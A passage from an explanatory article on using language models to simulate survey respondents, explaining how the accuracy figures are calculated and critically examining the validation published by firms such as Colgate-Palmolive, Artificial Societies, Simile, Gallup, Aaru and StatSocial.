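where P is the probability that the model gave to the answer. If it gave the right answer a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.3, and at 50% it is 0.7. The model can't get this penalty down to zero, because people with the same demographic details give different answers. Its best strategy is to match how often each answer occurs.

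Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. They measured how far the simulated answers would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the human ones. Training reduced this distance from 0.205 to 0.151 for Qwen2.5-14B, while GPT-4o scored 0.174. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B did no better than spreading the answers evenly over the scale, which scored 0.203. Resampling the human data gave a distance of 0.125, so training took the model about two thirds of the way to that benchmark.

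Accuracy in predicting individual answers fell slightly, from 72.9% to 69.5%. Matching the spread of answers can make individual predictions less accurate. Suppose 40% of customers rate a product 3, 30% rate it 2 and 30% rate it 4. Predicting 3 for everyone misses by 0.6 points on average. Assigning 2s, 3s and 4s at random in those proportions misses by 0.84, but only this method reproduces the spread. A different training method, which trained the model to favor the person's own answer over somebody else's, raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but matched the spread less well. A builder therefore has to decide whether the product will predict individuals or groups before choosing how to train it.

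Training helps more when the new question resembles the old ones. In a test with a smaller model, Kolluri and colleagues withheld a quarter of the versions across experiments and trained on the rest. The distance for the withheld versions fell by 71%, to less than the distance from resampling the human data. When they withheld questions, it fell by 49%. A company that has tested many advertisements with the same questionnaire is therefore in a good position to simulate responses to the next advertisement, but in a weaker one if it changes the questionnaire. These figures describe the answers to each version separately, not the difference between versions that an experiment measures.

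Binz and colleagues trained a related model, Centaur, on 160 psychology experiments. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), it accounts for more than 90% of the variation in human responses on some tasks and less than 10% on others. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses published summary statistics from psychology and management studies, and trains on virtual respondents instead of the original participants. Summaries are easier to get than raw data, but an average and a spread for each question don't show how one person's answers relate to each other, and several of the eight distortions arise in those relationships.

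### Respondents who influence one another

All these simulated people answer alone, but Artificial Societies puts its personas into a network. It builds their profiles from social media posts, other research and the client's own data, and links them according to observed interactions and past associations. Each persona answers from its profile, and a model of social influence then adjusts the answers. The company says it can draw on a database of more than two million profiles. For one client, it built more than 1,000 personas of people in American AI policy and mapped how they influence each other.

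The idea makes sense for questions about how a message spreads, since people do talk to each other before they make up their minds, but the published evidence for the network is thin. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) studied 33,299 chatbots on a social network with no human members. The paper's first author works for Artificial Societies. Over 28 days, the chatbots formed communities around a shared language, and English-speaking ones grouped with others that posted similar things. People also group together like this, but the study didn't test whether a network of chatbots can predict a change in human opinion.

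The company's own evaluation compares the full system with language models that have only an invented biography, so any advantage could come from the richer profiles, the network or both. Running the same personas with the links switched off would separate the two effects. It would also show whether the influence step makes the personas agree too much, which is a risk because simulated answers already tend to vary too little.

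### What the data cost and where they stop helping

Demographic details are easy to supply but of limited use. On the personality test, simulations given only demographics missed people's scores by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as assigning everyone the average score. With interviews and surveys, the error was 0.47.

Interviews are expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the first session and $30 for the second. By the recruitment firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first session and 1,052 of them finished the second. That comes to about $119,000, or $113 for each person in the final panel, before game winnings and the firm's fees. The second session accounts for about a quarter of the total. A builder could skip it, but would have no measure of how consistent the participants are.

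Most of an interview's value seems to come from a small part of it. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a point. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because random cuts keep fragments from the whole two hours, whereas a short interview has to skip subjects. The choice of subjects probably matters more than the length. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for questions about exercise.

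For a single question, asking some people may be cheaper than using twins. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on participants' demographic details and other survey answers. When they added 200 people's answers to the question being predicted, the model predicted the remaining answers with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as the interview simulations. With 841 people's answers, it reached 72.6% and matched the simulations that used both interviews and surveys. Twins become better value as the number of different questions grows, because the client pays for the interviews only once.

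Training on more participants doesn't always improve the model either. In SocSci210, the gains levelled off at about 10% of the participants, or roughly 190 people in an average experiment, though Kolluri and colleagues think larger models could learn more from the rest. The data cover only Americans answering closed questions, so adding more of the same would do little for a client who wants to simulate open-ended interviews or customers in another country.

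None of the prompts built from what people said about themselves improved the predictions in the games. Park and colleagues propose adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, with participants' consent. They haven't yet tested this on their panel, but a company that already holds its customers' purchase histories could try it without interviewing anyone.

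## Reading an accuracy figure

A simulation that a vendor calls "85% accurate" may get far fewer than 85% of answers right, because people in this field use "accurate" for at least seven different calculations. Caitlin's newsletter guide for product teams, *Your Synthetic Users primer*, contrasts two studies of digital twins, with results of 85% and 20%. The 85% is the normalized accuracy from the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues, in which the twins gave the wrong answer to almost one question in three. The 20%, from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), is a correlation of 0.20 between the twins' answers and people's. The two studies also asked different questions, so nobody can tell from these numbers which twins were better.

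### Counting exact matches

The simplest measure is exact-match accuracy:

exact-match accuracy = simulated answers identical to the person's own ÷ answers compared

An accuracy figure counts only exact matches, so if a customer answers "very likely", a simulation that answers "somewhat likely" is as wrong as one that answers "very unlikely". The figure also depends on how many options each question has. The twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and survey answers matched 83.8% of answers to two-option questions but 63.3% of answers on ordered scales. A vendor can therefore raise its score without improving its product by testing on more yes/no questions.

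Accuracy also rises when nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question. In the earlier GPT-4o run of the study, the simulations matched 94% of answers on one such question, whether a police officer may strike someone for using abusive language. But the correlation between simulated and real answers was −0.01, so the simulations were no better than chance at identifying the few people who answered differently.

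As a formula, the normalized accuracy behind that 85% is:

normalized accuracy = exact-match accuracy ÷ people's test-retest consistency

The division is reasonable, since a simulation can hardly be expected to predict an answer that the person would change two weeks later. But it raises every method's score, even if the method uses no information about the person. The table applies it to the General Social Survey results, where people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between a baseline that gives everyone the sample's most common answer and that 79.5%.

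| Method | Exact matches | Normalized accuracy | Share of the distance from baseline to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interviews | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interviews and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

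The formula for the last column is:

share of the distance = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

For interviews, this is (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 10.1 ÷ 20.2, which is 50%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the demographic simulation as 76% accurate after normalization, though it does barely better than ignoring the individual altogether. The interview simulation's 87% looks only slightly better than 76%, but it covers ten times as much of the distance. (The normalized values that Park and colleagues publish are up to a point higher than these, probably because they divide person by person before averaging.)

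The result depends heavily on the baseline. Random guessing would match 35% of the answers. Measured from there, the demographic simulation covers 57% of the distance instead of 5%, and the interview simulation covers 77%. But random guessing is too low a baseline to be useful, because most people who know anything about a subject can beat it by guessing the popular answer.

A client with a new question doesn't know its most common answer, which is one objection to using that answer as a baseline. Park and colleagues therefore also tested the most common answer from the public 2022 General Social Survey, which was available before they collected their data. It matched 56.3% of answers on the 132 questions they could compare. From that baseline, interviews cover about 53% of the distance and demographics about 10%, so the conclusion still holds.

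The ceiling also needs checking, because a simulation can exceed it. Suppose a person is undecided and answers "yes" at random 80% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always answers "yes" will match them 80% of the time, giving it a normalized accuracy of 118% (0.80 / 0.68). Normalized accuracy has also exceeded 100% in real data. GPT-4o's simulations scored 105% on whether a person has a supervisor at work.

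Careless participants also lower the ceiling, which raises normalized accuracy. If they repeat only 65% of their answers, a simulation that matches 60% gets a normalized accuracy of 92%. There is no sign of this problem in the Park study, and its ceiling is, if anything, high. On 131 questions, its participants' answers two weeks apart had an average correlation of 0.81, while other researchers had estimated a reliability of 0.73 from the General Social Survey's own repeated interviews.

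### Giving credit for near misses

For answers on a numerical scale, some researchers measure how far off each simulated answer is:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between simulated and real answers ÷ length of the scale)

Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and a twin that answers 6. The answers differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 83.3%. Accuracy here measures how close the answers are, so a twin can score 83.3% without matching any of the person's answers.

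Even guesses made without any information about a person can score high on this measure. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, a method that always chooses the midpoint scores 75%. In the study by Peng and colleagues, random guesses scored 63% and twins built from more than 500 answers per person scored 75%. On a scale from 1 to 7, a score of 75% means that answers were off by 1.5 points on average, which could be the difference between mild interest and indifference.

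### Matching the totals

Many clients don't need to predict individuals. They want to know what share of customers would choose each option, and for that they can compare the two sets of totals. One measure is the overlap of the answer distributions:

overlap = the smaller of the simulated and real shares for each option, added up

Suppose 50% of real customers prefer design A, 30% prefer B and 20% prefer C, while the simulated shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The overlap is 50 + 30 + 10, or 90%. The other common measure is the mean absolute error:

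mean absolute error = the gap between simulated and real shares, averaged over the options

Here the gaps are 10, 0 and 10 points, so the mean absolute error is 6.7 points. If the questionnaire had included two more designs that no real or simulated respondent chose, the error would have fallen to 4 points, though the overlap would still be 90%. Mean absolute errors are therefore comparable only between questions with similar numbers of options. Some vendors instead take one answer from each question and average the gaps across questions. That average can be small even when a few of the gaps are very large.

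An old survey is often the best baseline for totals. On the 132 questions mentioned above, answers from the 2022 General Social Survey overlapped about 93% with those of the participants in the Park study. The overlap was 89% for simulations given interviews and survey answers and 76% for those given demographics. The free public survey data therefore matched the participants better than any simulation did, but only because somebody had already asked the same questions. Before paying for simulated totals, a client should look for a published survey on the subject.

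A simulation's total can also be exactly right when its figure for every group is wrong. Suppose a shop has equal numbers of younger and older customers, and 80% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones want a delivery subscription, which makes 60% overall. A simulation that predicts 60% for both groups gets the total right, with an overlap of 100% and an error of zero, but the shop would not learn that its younger customers are twice as likely to want one. A simulation that reversed the two groups' figures would get the same score and lead the shop to advertise to the wrong people.

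Pew Research Center, whose own work depends on interviewing people, says studies have found that AI estimates reduce groups to stereotypes, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. Clients should ask for the error in each group they plan to act on, and how many real people in that group it was measured against.

### Two kinds of correlation

Correlation across people measures whether the customers who are keener than average have simulations that are also keener than average. To calculate it, convert each person's answer into its distance above or below the average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). Then do the same for the simulated answers:

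correlation = the average, over all the people, of (person's distance × simulation's distance)

The correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall perfectly together and around 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that the simulation accounts for, so a simulation with a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of them.

A simulation can rank people well and still get all their answers wrong. Peng and colleagues imagine two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point each time, so they are equally accurate, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. That would be enough for a company deciding whom to contact first, but not for estimating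 how many customers rate themselves 5 or higher.

Some studies instead report a correlation across questions. They correlate each person's answers with the simulation's answers to the same questions, then average the correlations over people. This usually gives a much higher number, because some questions get higher answers from nearly everyone, and a simulation can reproduce that pattern without any information about the individual.

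The interview simulations in the Park study show how large the difference can be. The correlation between simulated and real choices was 0.48 when calculated across each person's choices in the five economic games. It averaged 0.11 when calculated across people in one game at a time, which tests whether the simulations can tell the more generous players from the less generous ones. For personality traits, the two figures were 0.83 and 0.56. Both figures in each pair come from the same simulations and answers. A client who wants to know which customers will buy a product needs the correlation across people.

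### Agreement about effects

For experiments, researchers usually compare effect sizes:

effect size = (average with the change − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

An accuracy figure may be the correlation between simulated and human effects over a set of experiments. This correlation can be perfect even if every simulated effect is five times too large, because multiplying all the effects by the same number doesn't change it. The Park study reported a correlation of 0.92, but in the experiment with the largest effect, the effect size was 0.90 for people and 5.18 for the simulation. In another, it was 0.37 for people and 2.71 for the simulation. A client deciding whether a discount would pay for itself needs the ratio between simulated and human effects as well as the correlation.

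Part of the exaggeration comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If simulated answers vary too little, the standard deviation is too small, and the effect size is too large even when the difference between the averages is right. Park and colleagues attribute a little over a third of the exaggeration to this. It would help to also report the difference in the original units, such as points on the scale or percentage points.

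With only five experiments, the 95% confidence interval around that 0.92 runs from 0.22 to 0.99. An earlier version of the study contained a calculation error that multiplied the effect sizes in one experiment by about 23. Correcting it cut the correlation for GPT-4o's interview simulations from 0.98 to 0.68.

Vendors may instead count how often a simulation gets the direction of an effect right. Guessing would be right about half the time, and a false positive can count as correct. In one of the five experiments, the effect among people was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Simulations with demographics produced an effect of 0.23, which would be statistically significant by a standard test. This would still count as correct because both effects are positive.

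False alarms are even more common when simulations are used to compare how strongly different groups respond. Park and colleagues checked 30 such differences, for example between men and women. Their simulations based on interviews and survey answers showed 12 differences, and people showed no reliable difference in 11 of those 12 cases. Some of the 11 may be real differences that the human sample was too small to detect, but a client couldn't safely use this evidence to target customers.

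### Why a larger simulated panel doesn't help much

A formula shows why the 2.4 million simulated adults in the bank-switching example add so little. The expected error of an average has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + (variance ÷ number of respondents)

The bias is how far off the average would be with an unlimited number of respondents, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. A larger panel shrinks only the variance.

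Peng and colleagues found that the average answer of their twins differed from the average human answer by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations across 164 outcomes. Adding more twins does not reduce this bias, which contributes 0.124 (0.352 squared) to the squared error. People chosen at random from the population have no such bias, so the squared error of their average, in the same units, is 1 divided by their number. That reaches 0.124 with about eight people (1 ÷ 0.124 = 8.1), so an unlimited panel of these twins would estimate an average about as well as eight randomly chosen people. Peng and colleagues round the number to ten.

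The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error), assuming that simulated answers vary as much as human ones.

| Respondents | Typical error with twins (standard deviations) | Typical error with randomly chosen people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.35 | 0.003 |

On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, 0.352 standard deviations is about 18 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 10,000 simulated respondents would be plus or minus one point, because it does not include the bias.

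The figure of eight people is rough because it comes from an average over many outcomes, and the twins were much closer on some than on others. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the true equivalent is probably a little lower for this study. The best prompted simulations in the Park study did better, with an average bias of 0.16 standard deviations, equivalent to about 39 people. Real panels are biased too, because the people who join them differ from those who don't, so a fair comparison would include the panel's own bias in the same formula.

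The calculation also applies to a single average. If a simulation overrates two products by the same amount, the bias cancels out when a client compares them, and the ranking could be right even though both scores are wrong. Testing whether the bias cancels requires products that people have already rated.

### Questions to ask about any figure

- Which quantity does it measure? Ask for the formula, and for one question worked through from the raw answers to the final score. A company choosing which customers to contact needs a correlation across people, while one estimating demand needs the error in the totals.

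- What did a simpler method score on the same questions? For individual answers, the simpler method could be the most common answer or a demographic prompt. For totals, it could be last year's survey. A vendor that has the human answers can calculate these scores in an afternoon.

- What is the ceiling, and where does it come from? In the Colgate-Palmolive test, it was the agreement between two halves of a human panel, though Caitlin describes it as people answering the same survey again. The difference matters because two halves of a large panel agree more closely than two halves of a small one, so a small panel makes it easier to reach 90% of the ceiling.

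- Could the simulation or its developers have seen the answers, or answers to very similar questions? In a GPT-4o test with 100 participants, simulations built from survey answers were 64% accurate when Park and colleagues withheld only the question being predicted. Accuracy fell to 60% when they withheld all the questions in the same category.

- Who chose the questions and the people? Morris and colleagues, writing for a company that sells human surveys, found that a simulation came within about two points of a real poll on presidential approval and on voting for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. For another test, Verasight asked outside pollsters and market researchers to submit the questions, which makes it harder for a tester to pick favourable ones. The choice of people matters as well. The Park study's main figures cover only participants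 who came back for the second session, and simulations of those who didn't were about four points less accurate.

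## Checking the validation that vendors have published

The most detailed published test of a simulated consumer panel comes from a customer, not a vendor. Maier and colleagues, who work for Colgate-Palmolive and its consultancy PyMC Labs, released their software and published results for more than 20 variations of their test, including the bad ones. Vendors usually publish a percentage and a few sentences about where it came from, and the Colgate-Palmolive study shows how much such a percentage can leave out.

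### A written reply instead of a number

The method, called semantic similarity rating, converts a simulated consumer's short written reply about a product idea into a rating. One reply began "I'd probably buy it" and praised the convenience and the price. Readers might disagree on whether to score that as a 4 or a 5 out of 5, so the method spreads each reply over several ratings instead of choosing one.

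To do this, the researchers wrote a reference statement for each rating, from a purchase being unlikely (1) to a purchase being likely (5). A second program, an embedding model, turns the reply and each of the statements into a long list of numbers, which work like the coordinates of an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity. The reply is then shared out among the five ratings:

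share for a rating = (similarity to its statement − lowest of the five similarities) ÷ sum of these differences over all five ratings

Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.55 to the statements for 1 to 5. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20. The reply therefore counts as 10% of a 2, 25% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 25% of a 5, for an average of 3.8.

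The subtraction is needed because even opposite statements about buying something have similar arrows. Without it, the five shares in this example would all be between 18.5% and 21.5%, and almost every reply would produce the same flat spread. The drawback is that each reply gives one of the ratings a share of 0%. The researchers reduced this problem by repeating the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaging the results. They also averaged over two replies from each simulated consumer.

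### What the 90% measures

Colgate-Palmolive had tested each of the 57 product ideas on a different panel of 150 to 400 Americans. With GPT-4o, the products' average simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 with their average human scores. The 90% figure comes from comparing this correlation with the correlation between random halves of the human panels.

If both sets of averages roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.72 means the simulation and the human panel would agree on the better of two randomly chosen products about three times in four. With 57 products, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. Ranking the products was hard because most of the human averages lay between about 3.8 and 4.2, and a second human panel would also have ordered many pairs differently.

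The paper treats 100% as the highest attainable score, but a very good simulation could exceed it. Each half of a human panel contains random error, so the two halves agree with each other less well than either agrees with the product's true average. If the halves correlate at 0.8, a simulation that matched every true average would correlate with either half at √0.8, or about 0.89, and dividing that by 0.8 gives a score of 112%.

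The study also measured how well the simulation reproduced the spread of ratings. For each product, the researchers compared the shares of simulated and human consumers who gave a 1, who gave a 1 or a 2, and so on up the scale. They subtracted the largest gap from 1 to get a score. GPT-4o scored 0.88, so the largest gap averaged 12 percentage points. When the model had to answer with just a number, it scored 0.26, so the largest gap averaged 74 points.

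### Where the method failed

The next table shows how well each version ranked the products, as a percentage of the agreement between the two halves of the human sample. "Self-rated reply" means the same model wrote a reply and then, in a separate step, converted it into a number.

| Model and what it received | Number only | Self-rated reply | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image and demographics | 81.7% | 84.7% | 90.2% |
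| GPT-4o, text and demographics | 89.6% | 69.2% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image and demographics | 80.2% | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text and demographics | 67.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image only | not reported | 64.3% | 15.5% |

Semantic similarity rating came first in only one of these five setups. When GPT-4o read a description of the product instead of seeing the image, asking it for a number worked better, and nearly as well as the headline result. Semantic similarity rating did beat both alternatives on the spread of ratings every time, but a company that only wants to know which ideas to drop may not need that advantage.

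The choice of input mattered more than the paper's summary suggests. Maier and colleagues say that replacing the image with text "mildly reduces" performance in most experiments, but it lowered Gemini's performance by 17.6 points.

The bottom row is the most worrying. The researchers report 50% for a simulation without demographics, but that figure comes from the best of the six sets of reference statements. Averaging over all six, as they did for the headline result, gives 15.5%, or a raw correlation of 0.14. Yet the simulation scored 0.91 on the spread of ratings, better than in the headline result.

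It isn't clear why demographics matter so much. One possible reason is that every survey had different participants, so some products may have scored higher because of who rated them. A simulation given each person's age and income can reproduce those differences without taking the product itself into account.

The researchers' baseline gives some idea of how well a model can score using such clues alone. They trained a conventional statistical model on half of the surveys and tested it on the other half. Its inputs were five demographic facts about each person and the product's category, price tier and source, but nothing about the idea itself. It reached 65%, compared with 88% for semantic similarity rating on the same tests. The product ideas clearly improved the language model's score, but much of that score was achievable without them. However, the statistical model had human ratings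 to learn from, and the language model had none.

Nobody trained the language models on the survey answers, but the test wasn't fully held out, because the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys and tried several models before settling on two. They acknowledge that they don't know how well the statements would work elsewhere. They also tested one other question from the same surveys, about how relevant the idea was, using three new sets of statements. On that question, semantic similarity rating scored 82% and self-rated replies scored 91%.

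The models reproduced some differences between groups of customers better than others. Both gave lower ratings for interest in buying when the persona had money problems, as people with money problems did. GPT-4o reproduced the lower interest of both younger and older people, but Gemini reproduced only that of younger people. Neither model did as well on gender or region, although these made little difference to people's ratings. Only nine surveys recorded ethnicity.

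The simulated averages also varied more from product to product than the human ones, because the models gave unattractive ideas lower scores than people did. Maier and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since people tend to be too positive in surveys, but only sales data could show whether they are right. A company shouldn't apply its usual pass mark to simulated scores. GPT-4o's average was 3.77, compared with 4.0 for people, so a pass mark of 3.9 would reject some ideas that people would have passed.

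The simulated consumers also gave longer explanations than people, who often wrote little more than "It's good". The researchers count this as a benefit, but they didn't test whether the reasons matched those of real customers. A product team would need to know that before acting on them.

The researchers think the method worked because people have written so much online about products like these, and they warn that it may fail in product categories that people discuss less. Anyone can download the code and try it on their own surveys. But the paper replaces the real product ideas with an invented body wash, so an outsider would need Colgate-Palmolive's data to repeat the original test.

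### Artificial Societies

Artificial Societies says its simulated answers overlap with human answers by 86%, compared with 67% for language models that play an invented character. It puts the human ceiling, which is how well human results replicate, at 91%. Publishing a baseline and a ceiling with the result is good practice, and few vendors do it.

Artificial Societies describes the human data inconsistently. Its evaluation page has "1,000 past surveys" in a heading but 1,000 survey questions in the text below, and its comparison with Simile has "1,000 real UC Berkeley surveys". A survey often has dozens of questions, so 1,000 questions could come from 20 surveys on a handful of subjects. That would be a much narrower test than 1,000 separate surveys.

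It is also unclear when the 86% was measured. According to the comparison with Simile, the evaluation took place in January 2026, but Artificial Societies had already announced 86% accuracy, five points below the human benchmark, in September 2025. Its *December 2025 Update* (2025) then reported "major research breakthroughs" and a figure of 87%. A new evaluation in January could have happened to produce the same 86%. Either way, the figure may not describe what the company sells now, because in May 2026 it introduced another model, which it said made 65% fewer coherence errors.

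The December update also claims 80% "perfect ranking prediction" but doesn't define the term. If it means putting all the options in the same order as people did, the difficulty depends on the number of options. A random guess puts two options in the right order half the time, but five options only once in 120 tries on average.

Artificial Societies' *How Accurate Are AI Personas?* converts the 86% overlap to 95% by dividing it by the human ceiling (86 ÷ 91), and calls the result the optimal level of accuracy. By the same division, the invented characters would score 74%. The company argues that going above 95% would mean fitting the simulation to noise in the human data. This confuses the simulation's score with the human ceiling, which is 100% on this scale, so there are still five points to gain. A simulation also can't fit the noise in answers that neither it nor its developers have seen.

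It therefore matters whether the questions were held out, which Artificial Societies doesn't say in its summary of the evaluation. The surveys took place in the past, so the language model's training data may have included reports of some of the results.

The comparison also needs a simpler baseline than an invented character. If 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree, a forecast that always splits the answers evenly gets an overlap of 90%. With three options chosen by 50%, 30% and 20% of people, an even split gets 83%. An overlap of 86% could therefore be a good result or worse than an even split, depending on how many options the questions had and how evenly people divided among them. The company could settle this by publishing the score of an even split on the same questions.

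Simulated people score better on some of Artificial Societies' other measures when they are unlike real people. The vendor reports that its personas contradict themselves less than 2% of the time, compared with about 9% for people, and presents the lower figure as better. It also reports a score of 89% for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to related questions go together, which is near the top of the 60% to 95% range it gives for people. A client who wants easily readable interviews may welcome such consistency. But Park and colleagues found that simulated people's opinions fit together too neatly, a fault that would improve the scores on both measures.

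The company cites the peer-reviewed study by He, Wallis and colleagues as validation of the way it models groups, but the study didn't test predictions of human opinion.

Outsiders once had an easy way to check the product. In February 2025, the company launched Reach, which it said could predict engagement with LinkedIn posts with 72% to 89% accuracy. Engagement is recorded behaviour, so any user could have tested a prediction by publishing a post and counting the reactions. The company closed public access to Reach and its main platform in February 2026 to concentrate on large clients, so a test now requires a contract or the company's cooperation.

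### Simile and Gallup

The Next Web's *To find out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI* (2026) reports Simile's own claim that its answers are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the group. The introduction to Latent Space's *Simulation*, a podcast interview with Simile's chief executive, Joon Sung Park, gives the same range as accuracy "vs human focus groups". Focus groups produce discussions rather than scores, so it is unclear what a 99% match with one would mean. Neither source explains how Simile calculated the 99% figure.

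The bottom of the range has a clearer source. When the podcast's hosts asked how Simile tests its simulations, Park described the academic study he led at Stanford, which reported a normalized accuracy of 85% in its 2024 version. The study's twins ran on GPT-4o, a publicly available general-purpose model, with a two-hour interview in the prompt. The result is evidence that long interviews help, but it doesn't show how accurate the models Simile has trained since are, or how accurate twins built from much less data are, such as those at CVS Health.

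Park also said that leading general-purpose models score about 50% to 60% on the general population and as little as 20% to 30% on niche groups, compared with 85% for Simile. He didn't describe the tests. If the lower figures are raw and the 85% is normalized, the comparison overstates Simile's advantage. In the current version of the academic study, normalization raises the score of a general-purpose model given only demographic information from 60% to 76%. The fairness of the comparison also depends on whether the general-purpose models had the same information about each person as Simile's did.

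He also described a model trained on past experiments, but said that Simile doesn't sell it, and its products don't include the Stanford twins either. The founders' research is therefore about systems related to the product, not the product itself.

Artificial Societies, a competitor of Simile, made the same point in July 2026, writing that it knew of no published validation of Simile's commercial product on client work. It has an interest in saying so, but Park's answer on the podcast, which came out after Simile's funding round at the end of that month, gives no reason to doubt the claim.

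Other companies can also use the 85% figure. CleverX's *Simulation Engine* advertises 85% alignment between its simulated agents and real interviews, and lists the Stanford study first among the research behind its product. A CleverX client would need to know how CleverX's agents compare with the client's own customers, which a study of someone else's digital twins doesn't measure.

Simile may soon have the evidence to validate its product, because training and testing its planned confidence model would require many simulations already compared with real people. Publishing those comparisons, including the failures, would give buyers the product validation they lack.

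Gallup could also provide evidence. In autumn 2025, it began interviewing about 1,000 members of its American panel, whom it recruits at random from the population, and used the interviews to build agents with Simile's method. Marlar and Ritter say that Gallup is comparing the agents' answers with panel members' answers for individuals, whole surveys and the population. The design is strong because it checks individuals as well as totals.

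So far, Gallup has described its findings only in words. It says the agents' answers were close enough to people's to justify "continued exploration" for the questions it tested, especially those related to the interview topics. An average error of two points or of eight could fit that description. Marlar and Ritter also don't say whether the questions were held out or how the agents compared with a simpler method.

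Gallup plans to measure how much each additional piece of information about a person improves the predictions. Buyers could use this to judge whether a two-hour interview is worth its cost. Gallup will also compare different question formats and answer scales, which would show whether a method that does well on yes/no questions also does well on a five-point scale.

Gallup promised to publish the results, including any limitations, but apparently had not published any figures by early December 2026. The results will be valuable when they come. Gallup calls its validation independent, but it isn't fully so, because Gallup is also developing new sets of agents with Simile. Gallup's current practice is probably the best guide to its confidence in simulated responses. It won't use them in its published estimates or in place of people in the surveys it repeats to track opinion over time.

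### Aaru

Aaru's most striking evidence comes from its rerun of EY's survey of wealthy investors. In the original survey, 82% of people said they would keep their parents' financial adviser, compared with about 40% of the simulated investors in the rerun. Aaru puts the share of heirs who actually do so at 20% to 30%.

The simulation came closer than the survey, but almost any answer would have. If the true figure is 25%, the survey's 82% was off by 57 points, and any lower answer, even 0%, would have been closer. Halving the survey figure gives 41%, about the same as the simulation's. The case is good evidence that people overstate their loyalty to their parents' adviser, but it provides little evidence about whether Aaru can predict behaviour.

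The 20% to 30% may also not be directly comparable with the survey result. The survey asked people about a future decision, while any record of behaviour covers heirs who have already made theirs. The two groups may differ in wealth, age or how well they know the adviser, and those differences could explain part of the gap.

Aaru has records of behaviour for only two topics, and a simulation no better than the survey would still come closer to the records on both about a quarter of the time by luck. With records for 20 topics chosen in advance, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation for a simulation coming closer on all of them.

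Aaru's blind reruns of clients' old surveys are a better kind of test. The client hands over the questions, withholds the answers and compares them with the simulation's afterwards. The client can choose a survey it never published, so the model can't have seen the results, and can also score a simpler method on the same questions. But the public hears only about the reruns that Aaru or its clients choose to discuss. Ten successful reruns would be stronger evidence if Aaru had done 11 in total than if it had done 100.

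The same applies to elections. Aaru has simulated a New York primary, and an election is a fair test because nobody can know the result beforehand and everybody can check it afterwards. But one correct call would be weak evidence, since a coin toss picks the winner of a two-candidate race half the time. A convincing record would list every election Aaru has simulated, including the 2024 presidential election, with the date of each forecast and the polling average on that day. Polls are a hard baseline to beat. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, by Verasight, which sells human surveys, reports that synthetic data typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points in 14 races, compared with 6.4 points for same-day polling averages.

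### StatSocial

StatSocial's average error of 3.3 points comes from a comparison with published polls, so anyone can look up the human figures. But the model may have been trained on those figures, or the people tuning it may have seen them. StatSocial could avoid this problem by recording its predictions for a survey before the pollster releases the results.

A simulation that is off by one point on nine questions and by 24 points on the tenth has an average error of 3.3 points. Someone whose decision depended on the tenth question would be badly misled, so a buyer should ask for the error on every question.

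StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* advises clients to use at least 1,000 simulated respondents per segment and not to treat the answers as predictions about individuals. StatSocial says it builds each simulated respondent, or "twin", from one real person, but if clients follow its sensible warning about individuals, this gives them little benefit unless it makes the totals more accurate. StatSocial could test that by comparing its twins with invented people who have the same demographics.

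### How the published tests compare

The table covers the main test behind each claim. For Simile, that test is the founders' academic study, because it is the evidence Park cites.

| Test and result | Human data | Were the questions held out? | Simpler method for comparison | Who ran it | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs: 90% of the agreement between human halves | 57 product surveys, 9,300 people | Partly; researchers tuned the reference statements on the same surveys | Statistical model, 65% (88% for the simulation on the same tests) | The company and its consultancy | The method, yes; the test, only with the company's data |
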